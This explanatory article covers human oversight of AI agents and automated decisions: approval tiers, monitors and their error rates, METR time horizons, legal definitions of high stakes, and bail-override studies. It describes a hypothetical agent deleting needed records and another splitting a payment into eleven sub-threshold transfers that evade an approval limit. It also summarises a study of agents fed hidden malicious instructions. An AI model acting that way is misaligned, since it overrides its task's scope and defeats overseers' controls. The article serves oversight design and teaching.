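# Human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions and the monitoring of novel agent behaviour

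## Automated decisions, AI agents and the ways people oversee them

Human oversight of automated systems is everything people do to watch, correct, stop or answer for software that decides or acts. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or an action without a person working it out, as when a bank's program sets a credit limit. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment system.

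Because people cannot check everything that automated systems and AI agents do, organisations usually require a person's approval only for high-stakes decisions, those where errors would be severe, hard to reverse or widely felt. They cover the rest with continuous monitoring, the ongoing examination of a system's behaviour in real use. Monitoring is harder because it has to detect kinds of problems that nobody specified in advance.

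### A loan score and an agent at work

A bank might use software to score loan applications. The software calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and recommends refusing the loan, but a loan officer makes the decision. The score can harm the applicant only if the officer acts on it. If the bank let the software send the refusal letter, the recommendation would become an automated decision, even though the scoring formula had not changed.

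Suppose an engineer at a retail company finds a storage server nearly full and asks an agent to free up space. The agent works for three hours and takes 300 actions. An action is one step by which an agent changes something outside itself, such as running a command or sending a message. The engineer has not planned these actions and may not know what they will be. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, so a bad action at step 40 can affect the other 260, whereas a bad score is a single error about one applicant.

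The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act, with direct effects on the environment and on connected systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people often conflate in everyday talk. The loan score is only a recommendation, whereas the agent on the storage server carries its decisions through to execution hundreds of times in an afternoon.

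### One action from request to effect

The language model in an AI agent produces only text. An ordinary program around it, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions.

The engineer types the request. The scaffold sends it to the model with a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a command that lists the server's folders by size. The scaffold runs the command and sends the listing back to the model, which replies with another command, and the cycle repeats many times. Two hours in, the model replies with a command to delete a 300-gigabyte folder of old sales exports. At this point the command is only text, and the folder is intact. The scaffold checks whether the agent's account has permission to delete there and whether any rule requires a person's approval. If neither check stops the command, the operating system deletes the folder, including exports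 that an accountant needs three weeks later for a tax audit. The scaffold reports success, and the model continues with the next folder.

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action, which in this case are the line of text, the choice of that folder and the deletion. They also distinguish access control, which governs what data a program may reach, from what they call action control, which applies when the agent does something. Access control, the older kind, was not enough here because the agent had valid permission but should not have used it on that folder. Unless somebody has built in a pause, perhaps a fraction of a second passes between the line of text and the deletion.

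### Before, during and after

Human validation, a person's approval of a particular decision or action before it takes effect, belongs in that pause. The loan officer confirms the refusal before the letter goes out. The scaffold shows the delete command to the engineer and waits. This is the only point at which a person can prevent the harm of that action, provided they recognise it as harmful. If each approval takes two minutes, the engineer spends ten hours approving 300 actions for a job that takes the agent three hours, and the agent is idle while it waits. Because the engineer sees one command at a time, they can also approve every step and miss harm that builds up from steps that each look innocent.

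A person can instead watch the agent as it runs and stop it if necessary. Bengio and colleagues list real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene in a running agent among their research priorities, and they include interruptibility in ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Watching will not bring back the sales exports, but it may save the next folder if the watcher is fast enough. An agent that takes three hundred actions in three hours takes one every 36 seconds, so somebody who needs three minutes to understand what is going wrong stops it five actions late. Watching doesn't slow the agent, but it takes up a person's full three hours, so organisations tend to use a monitor instead. This is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads an agent's record and flags behaviour for attention. Stopping an agent also carries a risk, because one halted halfway through moving a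 database leaves half of the data in each place. At the bank, the equivalent is a manager who notices at noon that refusals have doubled since the morning and switches the scoring off.

Review and correction come after the effect. An officer reverses the refusal after the applicant appeals, or the engineer restores the folder from a backup, if there is one. Review can repair whatever is reversible and keep the same mistake from happening again, without slowing the agent. But the harm lasts until someone finds it, which took three weeks in the accountant's case, and an applicant who never learns that software contributed to the refusal may never appeal. Review also needs a record. Darapaneni and colleagues describe one that runs from the source data through recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Without such a record, the accountant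 can establish little more than that the folder is missing.

### Catch rate, miss rate and false alarm rate

The same three measures describe the mistakes of both human reviewers and monitors. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do harm. A monitor checks each action before it runs and blocks the ones it flags.

| | Flagged and stopped | Let through | Total |
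|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All actions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the monitor stops, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the share it lets through, 4 of 20, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the monitor flags, 49 of 980, or 5%.

The 5% false alarm rate is a share of harmless actions, while the 80% catch rate is a share of harmful ones. Because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to one, about three out of every four flags are false. If only 2 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for fewer than two catches. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a monitor that never flagged anything would correctly classify 980 of the 1,000 actions in the original example without catching any harmful ones.

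Setting a monitor to catch more harmful actions also makes it raise more false alarms. Many monitors score each action by how suspicious it looks, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an action is flagged. With a lower threshold, this monitor might catch 19 of the 20 harmful actions, but its false alarm rate would rise to 20%, holding up 196 harmless actions. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed action would do and how disruptive an interruption would be, and both differ between a payment system and a folder of drafts.

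### How far agents have come by late 2026

How much work there is to oversee depends partly on what agents can do. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

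METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks, and times them. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and in its simplest form the curve is

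P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, b a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon for 80% success comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would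 take people far longer, though most of the human times for them are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR states that it is not the time for which an agent can act by itself, so it does not justify leaving an agent alone for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and may finish a week of skilled human work in much less than a week. A 50% success rate is also a low standard of reliability, and the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours,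 on tasks of roughly that length. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor cannot tell from the horizon alone which of these groups a given task belongs to.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty about human completion times in METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples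 of the horizon do not represent equal gains, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Models do less well on work without a checkable answer. METR also had models design new evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came close to producing something useful, while models from a year earlier had clearly fallen short. OpenAI similarly reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees actually give them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also relays estimates that the investor Ramez Naam made from company data, which put the time horizon for real work at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The estimates from METR's chart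 were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's figures are one investor's calculations, reported second-hand, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the gap is consistent with what METR and OpenAI found. It matters for oversight because much of the work that organisations give to agents has no checkable answer.

Capability is also separate from autonomy, which is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. A very capable agent that must ask before every command has less autonomy than a mediocre one that can act without asking. METR measures the model's capability, while the organisation that deploys the agent sets its autonomy.

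### Approval for a few decisions, monitoring for the rest

In the common arrangement, the organisation keeps a short list of actions that need human validation, such as payments above a certain sum, messages to customers, or changes to who can log in. Whether an action belongs on the list depends on how bad an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. All other actions run immediately, and a monitor reads the record as it grows. When the monitor flags something, the system passes the decision to a person, which is called escalation.

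This arrangement can save the engineer a lot of time. Suppose that 6 of the agent's 300 actions on the storage server are on the list. The engineer needs 12 minutes to review them, at two minutes each. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% wrongly flags about 15 of the other 294, which take another half an hour. The total is about 42 minutes, plus the time spent on actions the monitor flags correctly, compared with ten hours for approving every action.

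This saving has drawbacks. When a flag refers an action to a person for a decision, a harmful action can get through because the monitor misses it or because the person approves it. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and the person stops three quarters of those, together they stop 60%, or 12 of the 20 in the table. A person who has just approved a long run of false alarms may well stop fewer. If the monitor reads the record only after each action has run, so that the agent doesn't have to wait, even a correct flag comes too late to stop that action. Bengio and colleagues also warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

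The command that deleted the sales exports would not have matched anything on the list. It moved no money, reached no customer and changed nobody's login, and whoever drew up the list had not thought of old spreadsheets. Someone could have stopped the command in time only if a monitor checked commands before they ran and flagged that one line among 300.

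## What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision are the harm that would follow if it were wrong. A decision is high-stakes when that harm would be severe, hard to reverse, spread across many people or damaging to somebody's rights, and any one of these is enough. A wrong drug dose may kill a single patient. A $3 billing error is trivial for one customer, but if a phone company makes it ten million times, it costs customers $30 million. An unlawful visa refusal damages a person's rights even if they lose no money.

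Organisations need a definition like this to decide which actions require human validation, because a list of familiar examples can miss an action like deleting the sales exports.

### Severity, reversibility, reach and rights

Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account can unfreeze it in seconds, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. A thank-you email to a supplier is irreversible but harmless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for using AI models to build, defend and test software, treats the two as separate criteria and ranks reversibility as the most important, because an error that somebody can undo is only a setback.

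*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If an agent posts a customer list on a public page and removes it a minute later, even a perfect backup can't reverse the disclosure, because somebody may have copied the list.

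Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, on a scale from R0, which includes tools that only read data, to R4, which includes tools that send information to outsiders. About 62% of the tools were R0, and 115 of the other 203 were R4. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, only 75 stayed the same and 67 went up. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could repair it, which depends on the organisation as much as on the tool.

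*Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the law's high-risk category. The criteria include how intense the harm would be, how many people it could reach, whether they can opt out, and whether they are in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome can be reversed, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A discriminatory loan refusal is therefore not easily reversible under the Act, even if the bank can overturn it on appeal.

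### Stakes, uncertainty and difficulty

The stakes of a decision are the consequences of getting it wrong, which are separate from uncertainty, the likelihood that it is wrong. A streaming service's film recommendation may be very uncertain, but a bad one wastes only the viewer's evening. A payroll agent may be almost certain to have the right account for the monthly wages of 2,000 employees, but the transfer is still high-stakes because an error could leave them unpaid.

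Difficulty is also distinct from stakes. Deleting the sales exports took one line, while an agent that works for days on a hard mathematical problem in a sealed test environment can't damage anything outside it.

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that affect the impact of an error, such as reversibility and the scope of the agent's actions, from factors that affect its likelihood, such as task complexity and autonomy. Access to external systems is on both lists, since an agent on the open web can leak data and can also pick up hostile instructions.

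An agent that decides when to ask a person has to weigh the impact and likelihood of a mistake, and models do this inconsistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models decisions such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction from the available information would be, then let it act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Most models also overrated their own accuracy. In 66% of the combinations of model and condition, the model's behaviour implied a higher accuracy than it actually had.

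Telling a model about the stakes didn't reliably help. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62% of the time, and only 64% of the time when told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation. It reached 79% when it also reasoned at length before choosing. Training it to calculate the expected cost raised the figure to nearly 100%, as long as it received the accuracy figure. The models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better, but an organisation should test when its own agent escalates before relying on it to do so.

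### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action takes someone's time, and the reviewer may block a good action by mistake. A simple rule weighs these costs against the harm that a review prevents. It uses six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- d, the reviewer's catch rate
- c, the cost of one review
- f, the reviewer's false alarm rate
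- B, the cost of blocking a good action

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the organisation always pays c. A harmful action still gets through if the reviewer misses it, which adds p × (1 − d) × L, and wrongly blocked actions add (1 − p) × f × B. The review therefore pays for itself when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, a review costs $20, the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of good actions, and each wrong block costs $500. The expected cost of each review is then $20 + 0.999 × 0.02 × $500, or about $30. If the reviewer stops half of the harmful actions, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.0005 × L, where L is the loss from one harmful action. Review is therefore worthwhile only when L is above about $60,000.

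The threshold is sensitive to these assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Situation | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|
| Reviewer stops half of harmful actions | about $60,000 |
| Reviewer stops 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured in people | about $220,000 |
| Reviewer stops half, but only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | about $600,000 |
| Reviewer stops half, and sees only actions that a monitor has flagged | about $3,800 |

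The last row is for a monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, assuming that the reviewer does equally well on flagged actions. A flag raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.1% to about 1.6%, so escalating flagged actions for review is economically worthwhile for much smaller losses.

Fewer reviews are worthwhile when the reviewer is poor, as in the second row, and even those above the threshold miss most of the harm. If an action could cause a loss of $10 million, a review with a 13.6% catch rate is easily worth its cost, but the organisation also needs other protection.

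DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a simpler rule, which assumes that the human reviewer never makes a mistake. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the labour cost of an escalation and L is the cost of an error. With the figures above, this rule would justify a review for any loss over $20,000, but accounting for the reviewer's errors triples that threshold.

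False alarms can become the main cost when an agent takes many actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. At $500 each, they would cost $5 million.

### Losses without a price

The rule needs a figure for L, and some losses don't have one. A bank can estimate what a bad loan costs it, but a person's right not to suffer discrimination has no market price. An organisation could choose a very large number, but the result would then depend mostly on that choice. It could also require that some decisions always involve a person, whatever the calculation shows, as laws often do.

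The rule also does not specify whose losses count. When a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, the applicant may lose a house, while the bank may lose only some interest. The bank pays for the review, so if it counts only its own losses, it will review too little. Several of the AI Act's criteria, such as dependence and imbalance of power, apply to people in the applicant's position.

Expected loss can also understate the importance of preventing a catastrophe. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $60,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $60 million both have an expected loss of $60. A small company could survive losing $60,000 but not $60 million, so it has reason to spend more on preventing the larger loss. The one-in-a-million probability is also harder to estimate, particularly for an agent that has never failed in that way before.

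The catch rate also varies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. In this model, reviewing a minor action can make the reviewer worse at judging a major one, an effect that the rule for a single action leaves out.

Finally, instead of reviewing an action or just letting it run, the organisation could reduce L by making a backup before each deletion or capping payments. If a backup costs a few cents and makes a mistaken deletion reversible, it is better value than a $20 review that misses half of all mistakes.

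### Three ways to draw the line

Few organisations calculate the threshold for every action. Most rely on categories, and the best-known ones come from EU law, UK law and the companies that build agents.

The AI Act classifies systems by the use their providers intend. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, so a dangerous use that isn't on it is not high-risk under this part of the law until the Commission adds it. For example, the list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals but not software that scores companies, even if the owner's finances help to secure the loan. Safety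 components of products are covered by a separate route, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Credit-scoring software stays on the EU's list of high-risk systems even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Under the guidelines, a high-risk system must have human oversight, so having it is not a reason to classify the system lower. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

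Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is significant if it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives examples. Deciding whether somebody qualifies for a benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, while recommending a film usually doesn't. The same decision can be minor for most people but significant for a child or somebody else at risk. If an organisation can't reliably tell these groups apart, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

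This test is more flexible than the EU's list but less predictable, and ministers can use regulations to change which decisions count as similarly significant. The consequences also differ. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules in force since February 2026 replaced a general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards. For most significant automated decisions, the organisation must inform the person and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The law therefore relies largely on review after the decision and requires human validation beforehand only in narrower cases. These rules don't apply if a person, such as a loan officer, is genuinely involved in the decision.

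Companies that build agents usually classify individual actions. AWS's guidance *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* rates each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes of action, ranging from reading data, through drafting documents and moving funds, to creating other agents.

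The IMDA framework describes how one company, Dayos, sorted its internal IT requests into tiers. Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposed a repair and an engineer approved it. The agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

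Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. The company can change the password again, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent resets the password for an impostor who then reads the employee's email. Assigning an action to the right tier requires someone to trace its effects beyond the setting it changes.

OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The review rule supports relaxing oversight as p falls, but the stakes remain the same. A $1 million payment to the wrong account is as damaging from a reliable agent as from an unreliable one.

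The legal categories and the developers' tiers pick out different decisions:

| Decision or action | EU list | UK "significant decision" | Developers' tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a person credit | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the developer rates the impact |
| Paying another company $1 million | No | No | Approval |
| Permanently deleting business records | No | No | Approval |
| Recommending a film | No | Usually not | No approval |

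The two legal tests protect people from decisions about them, but largely don't cover damage to an organisation's own money and data. Tiers based on reversibility cover that damage, but a refusal may be ranked too low because the organisation could technically reverse it. An organisation whose agents both handle applications and run its computers needs both the legal tests and the reversibility tiers.

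### Small decisions that add up

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $20 without approval, and the agent misreads the returns policy. After 10,000 wrong refunds of $15 each, the shop has lost $150,000, although no single refund was large enough to need approval.

The rule fails here because it applies to each refund separately, but one misreading of the policy caused all the losses. The high-stakes decision was how to interpret it. Having a person check that interpretation once would take about as much work as checking one refund.

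An organisation may not know in advance which errors will repeat, so it can also limit how much irreversible change an agent makes in total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The agent keeps a running total and must stop for renewed human authorisation when it reaches a limit. If each refund scored 0.01 and the limit were 5, the shop's agent would stop after 500 refunds and a loss of $7,500. If small refunds scored 0, they would not add to the total, and the budget would never stop the agent from issuing them.

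Errors can also feed into one another, as when an agent invents a stock figure and then uses it to place orders. Darapaneni and colleagues include this effect in a formula for how many actions to leave unreviewed. If a is the share of actions without review, c the cost of a review, H the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β the strength with which errors spread, the expected cost per action is

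(1 − a) × c + a × H × (1 + βa)

If errors don't spread, β is 0, and the best policy is to review nothing when H is less than c. If they do spread, the best share is (c − H) / (2βH), provided this lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the cost of a review, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The formula assumes that a review catches every error, so the exact share is optimistic, but it shows why checking some low-stakes actions can be worthwhile.

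### Large actions in small steps

A company might require approval for payments above $5,000. An agent that needs to pay $50,600 could make eleven payments of $4,600, each within the limit. It might do this without trying to avoid oversight, for example if the payment system rejected the full amount and the agent looked for another way to finish its task.

The obvious remedy is to judge the steps together. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, several components count as one system if they jointly influence a decision on the high-risk list, and the same applies to the linked actions of AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing groups of agents as a whole, because together they may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

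Waghmare and Sufi tested a version of this idea on recordings of agents, some of which had received malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. In 29 recordings, the attack succeeded through an action the researchers could identify. A policy of asking for approval only before high-severity actions would have paused 9 of the 29 for approval. Asking before every action that changed something would have paused 18. A "session guard", which also took account of the agent's earlier actions, would have paused all 29. Once the agent had read any data, the guard treated every later action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

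In harmless recordings, the guard required only nine more approvals than the policy based on changes (1,904 compared with 1,895). Its whole advantage came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, and all the recordings used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result is good evidence that the order of actions matters, but these limits make it weak evidence for how often this guard would work elsewhere.

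Someone has to decide which steps to judge together. Adding up payments to the same supplier over a day catches the eleven payments, but would miss them if they were spread over a fortnight or sent to eleven accounts. If the company adds up all payments, the agent soon needs approval for routine purchases.

### Stakes that appear afterwards

The stakes of a decision should be judged by what could plausibly go wrong, given what people know at the time. If stakes depended only on what eventually happened, an organisation could never use them to decide what to review. When the agent deleted the sales exports, nobody knew that the accountant would need them. But permanently deleting 300 gigabytes of unfamiliar business records would have been high-stakes even if nobody had ever needed them.

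An action that is easy to reverse at first may also become harder to reverse later. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had someone else edit it before they tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved both people's legitimate text when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

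One response is to treat anything unfamiliar as high-stakes. Waghmare and Sufi's system puts unrecognised actions in R4, and the IMDA framework suggests blocking new kinds of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. This catches some surprises but causes more interruptions. It would not have prevented the loss of the exports if the organisation had already classified deletion as routine. If the folder had instead been moved to a holding area for 90 days, it would still have been available when the accountant asked for it after three weeks.

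### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting for a human review causes harm. Suppose an agent detects an intruder copying patient records from a hospital server. The agent could disconnect the server immediately, but a person needs ten minutes to assess the request, and the intruder will finish copying in four.

The review rule can include this by adding W, the loss from delaying a good action:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × (f × B + W)

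If W is $5,000 and the other figures are the same as before, the loss above which review is worth its cost rises from about $60,000 to about $10 million. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses the same problem as a ratio between the time available for a decision and the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter, a person can't validate each action, so the organisation must either let the system act without that validation or not automate the task.

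The standard advice for when a reviewer is absent can be harmful here. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The IMDA framework suggests refusing the action when nobody is available. Refusal is safe for most payments, but refusing to disconnect the hospital's server lets the intruder finish, while disconnecting it could interrupt treatment. Somebody has to work out the safer default for each kind of emergency beforehand.

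The hospital can authorise the agent in advance to isolate a server but not to erase it, and have a person check the decision immediately afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise accepts that an emergency may justify making a change without an independent check first, under certain conditions. A bank that suspects fraud could freeze an account at once and have an employee review the case within the hour. The ICO says the freeze can itself be a significant decision. The longer the review takes, the more the freeze harms an innocent customer.

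## Arguments for leaving high-stakes decisions to a person

Many people would object to a court without a judge even if they learned that software made fewer mistakes. Their objection falls outside the review rule, which counts only the losses a reviewer prevents. One argument for leaving high-stakes decisions to a person is that a reviewer can prevent errors. Others are that somebody must answer for the harm, that the people affected deserve a hearing, and that it is wise to pause before an irreversible action. These arguments support different kinds of human involvement, and not all of them depend on the reviewer's catch rate.

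### People correct the machine's errors

The error-correction argument has three premises:

1. People and machines make different mistakes.
2. A person who reviews a machine's decisions can therefore recognise some of its mistakes.
3. When people override the machine, they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

If all three are true, a machine with a human reviewer makes better decisions than the machine alone. The claim that overrides do more good than harm is the most doubtful, because reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If e is the machine's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the reviewer's false alarm rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

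e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an automated system is wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions and a reviewer catches half of these errors. If the reviewer also overturns more than 5 of the 90 correct decisions (about 5.6%), the final decisions contain more errors than the system's own. If the system is wrong only once in 100 decisions and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, overturning more than about 0.5% of the correct decisions is enough to make the results worse. A reviewer who improved the decisions of an early version of the system may therefore worsen those of a later version.

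Bail hearings provide some of the best evidence on the effects of human overrides of algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision and often overrides the recommendation.

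Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare the judges with the algorithm. The economists addressed this problem by using the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, and the outcomes of those cases helped them estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release. The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since a judge who releases fewer people will tend to see less misconduct even if their judgement is poor.

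The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so their advantage probably came from information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on release faced a new charge for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants.

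An experiment with lower stakes also counts against the claim that overrides help. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes how Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at a Swiss university to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students worked from short personal profiles and could get an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. The researchers made the two sets of estimates almost identical. Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

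Human involvement made people more willing to use the model, but the students' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. The loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, and when they did, they made smaller adjustments.

Neither result rules out useful overrides. The students were unlikely to have information that the model lacked. The best judges apparently did have such information, and they improved on the algorithm. Bail judges also work under poor conditions. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes them as mostly untrained, with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant. The error-correction argument is therefore sound for reviewers who have relevant information that the machine lacks and use it well. An organisation can find out whether its reviewers meet this condition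 by recording their overrides and checking the outcomes.

Checking decisions is harder when people disagree about what counts as an error. Bail judges have one legal aim, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. A judge passing sentence also weighs retribution against mercy, so a misconduct rate cannot show that a merciful sentence was a mistake. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue against the view that flawed human judgement justifies using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

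### Somebody must answer for the harm

The accountability argument doesn't assume that the reviewer improves the decision:

1. When a decision causes serious harm, a person should answer for it by explaining it, helping to put it right and accepting a penalty if they were at fault.
2. Software cannot answer for harm in this way.
3. If software decides alone, there may be no person who can fairly answer for the result.
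4. A person who approves a decision can fairly answer for it.

Therefore, a person should approve any decision that could cause serious harm.

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that there may be nobody to answer for what a machine does. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Blaming them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would achieve nothing. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. When the agent deleted the sales exports, for example, the engineer had asked only for free space, and the company that trained the model did not know the exports existed.

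A law can close part of this gap without human validation by making an organisation pay for any damage its software does, much as some laws make the owners of dangerous animals pay for injuries the animals cause. The victim then receives compensation even if nobody was at fault. But the payment doesn't identify anyone who made the decision and can explain it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish challenged the idea that the human in an automated system can fairly be held responsible for what the system does. In a car crash, the crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had little control and protecting the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot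 disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

An engineer who approves 300 commands in one day could be in the same position. The record would show the engineer's name next to the command that deleted the exports, but not the name of the manager who allowed two minutes for each approval.

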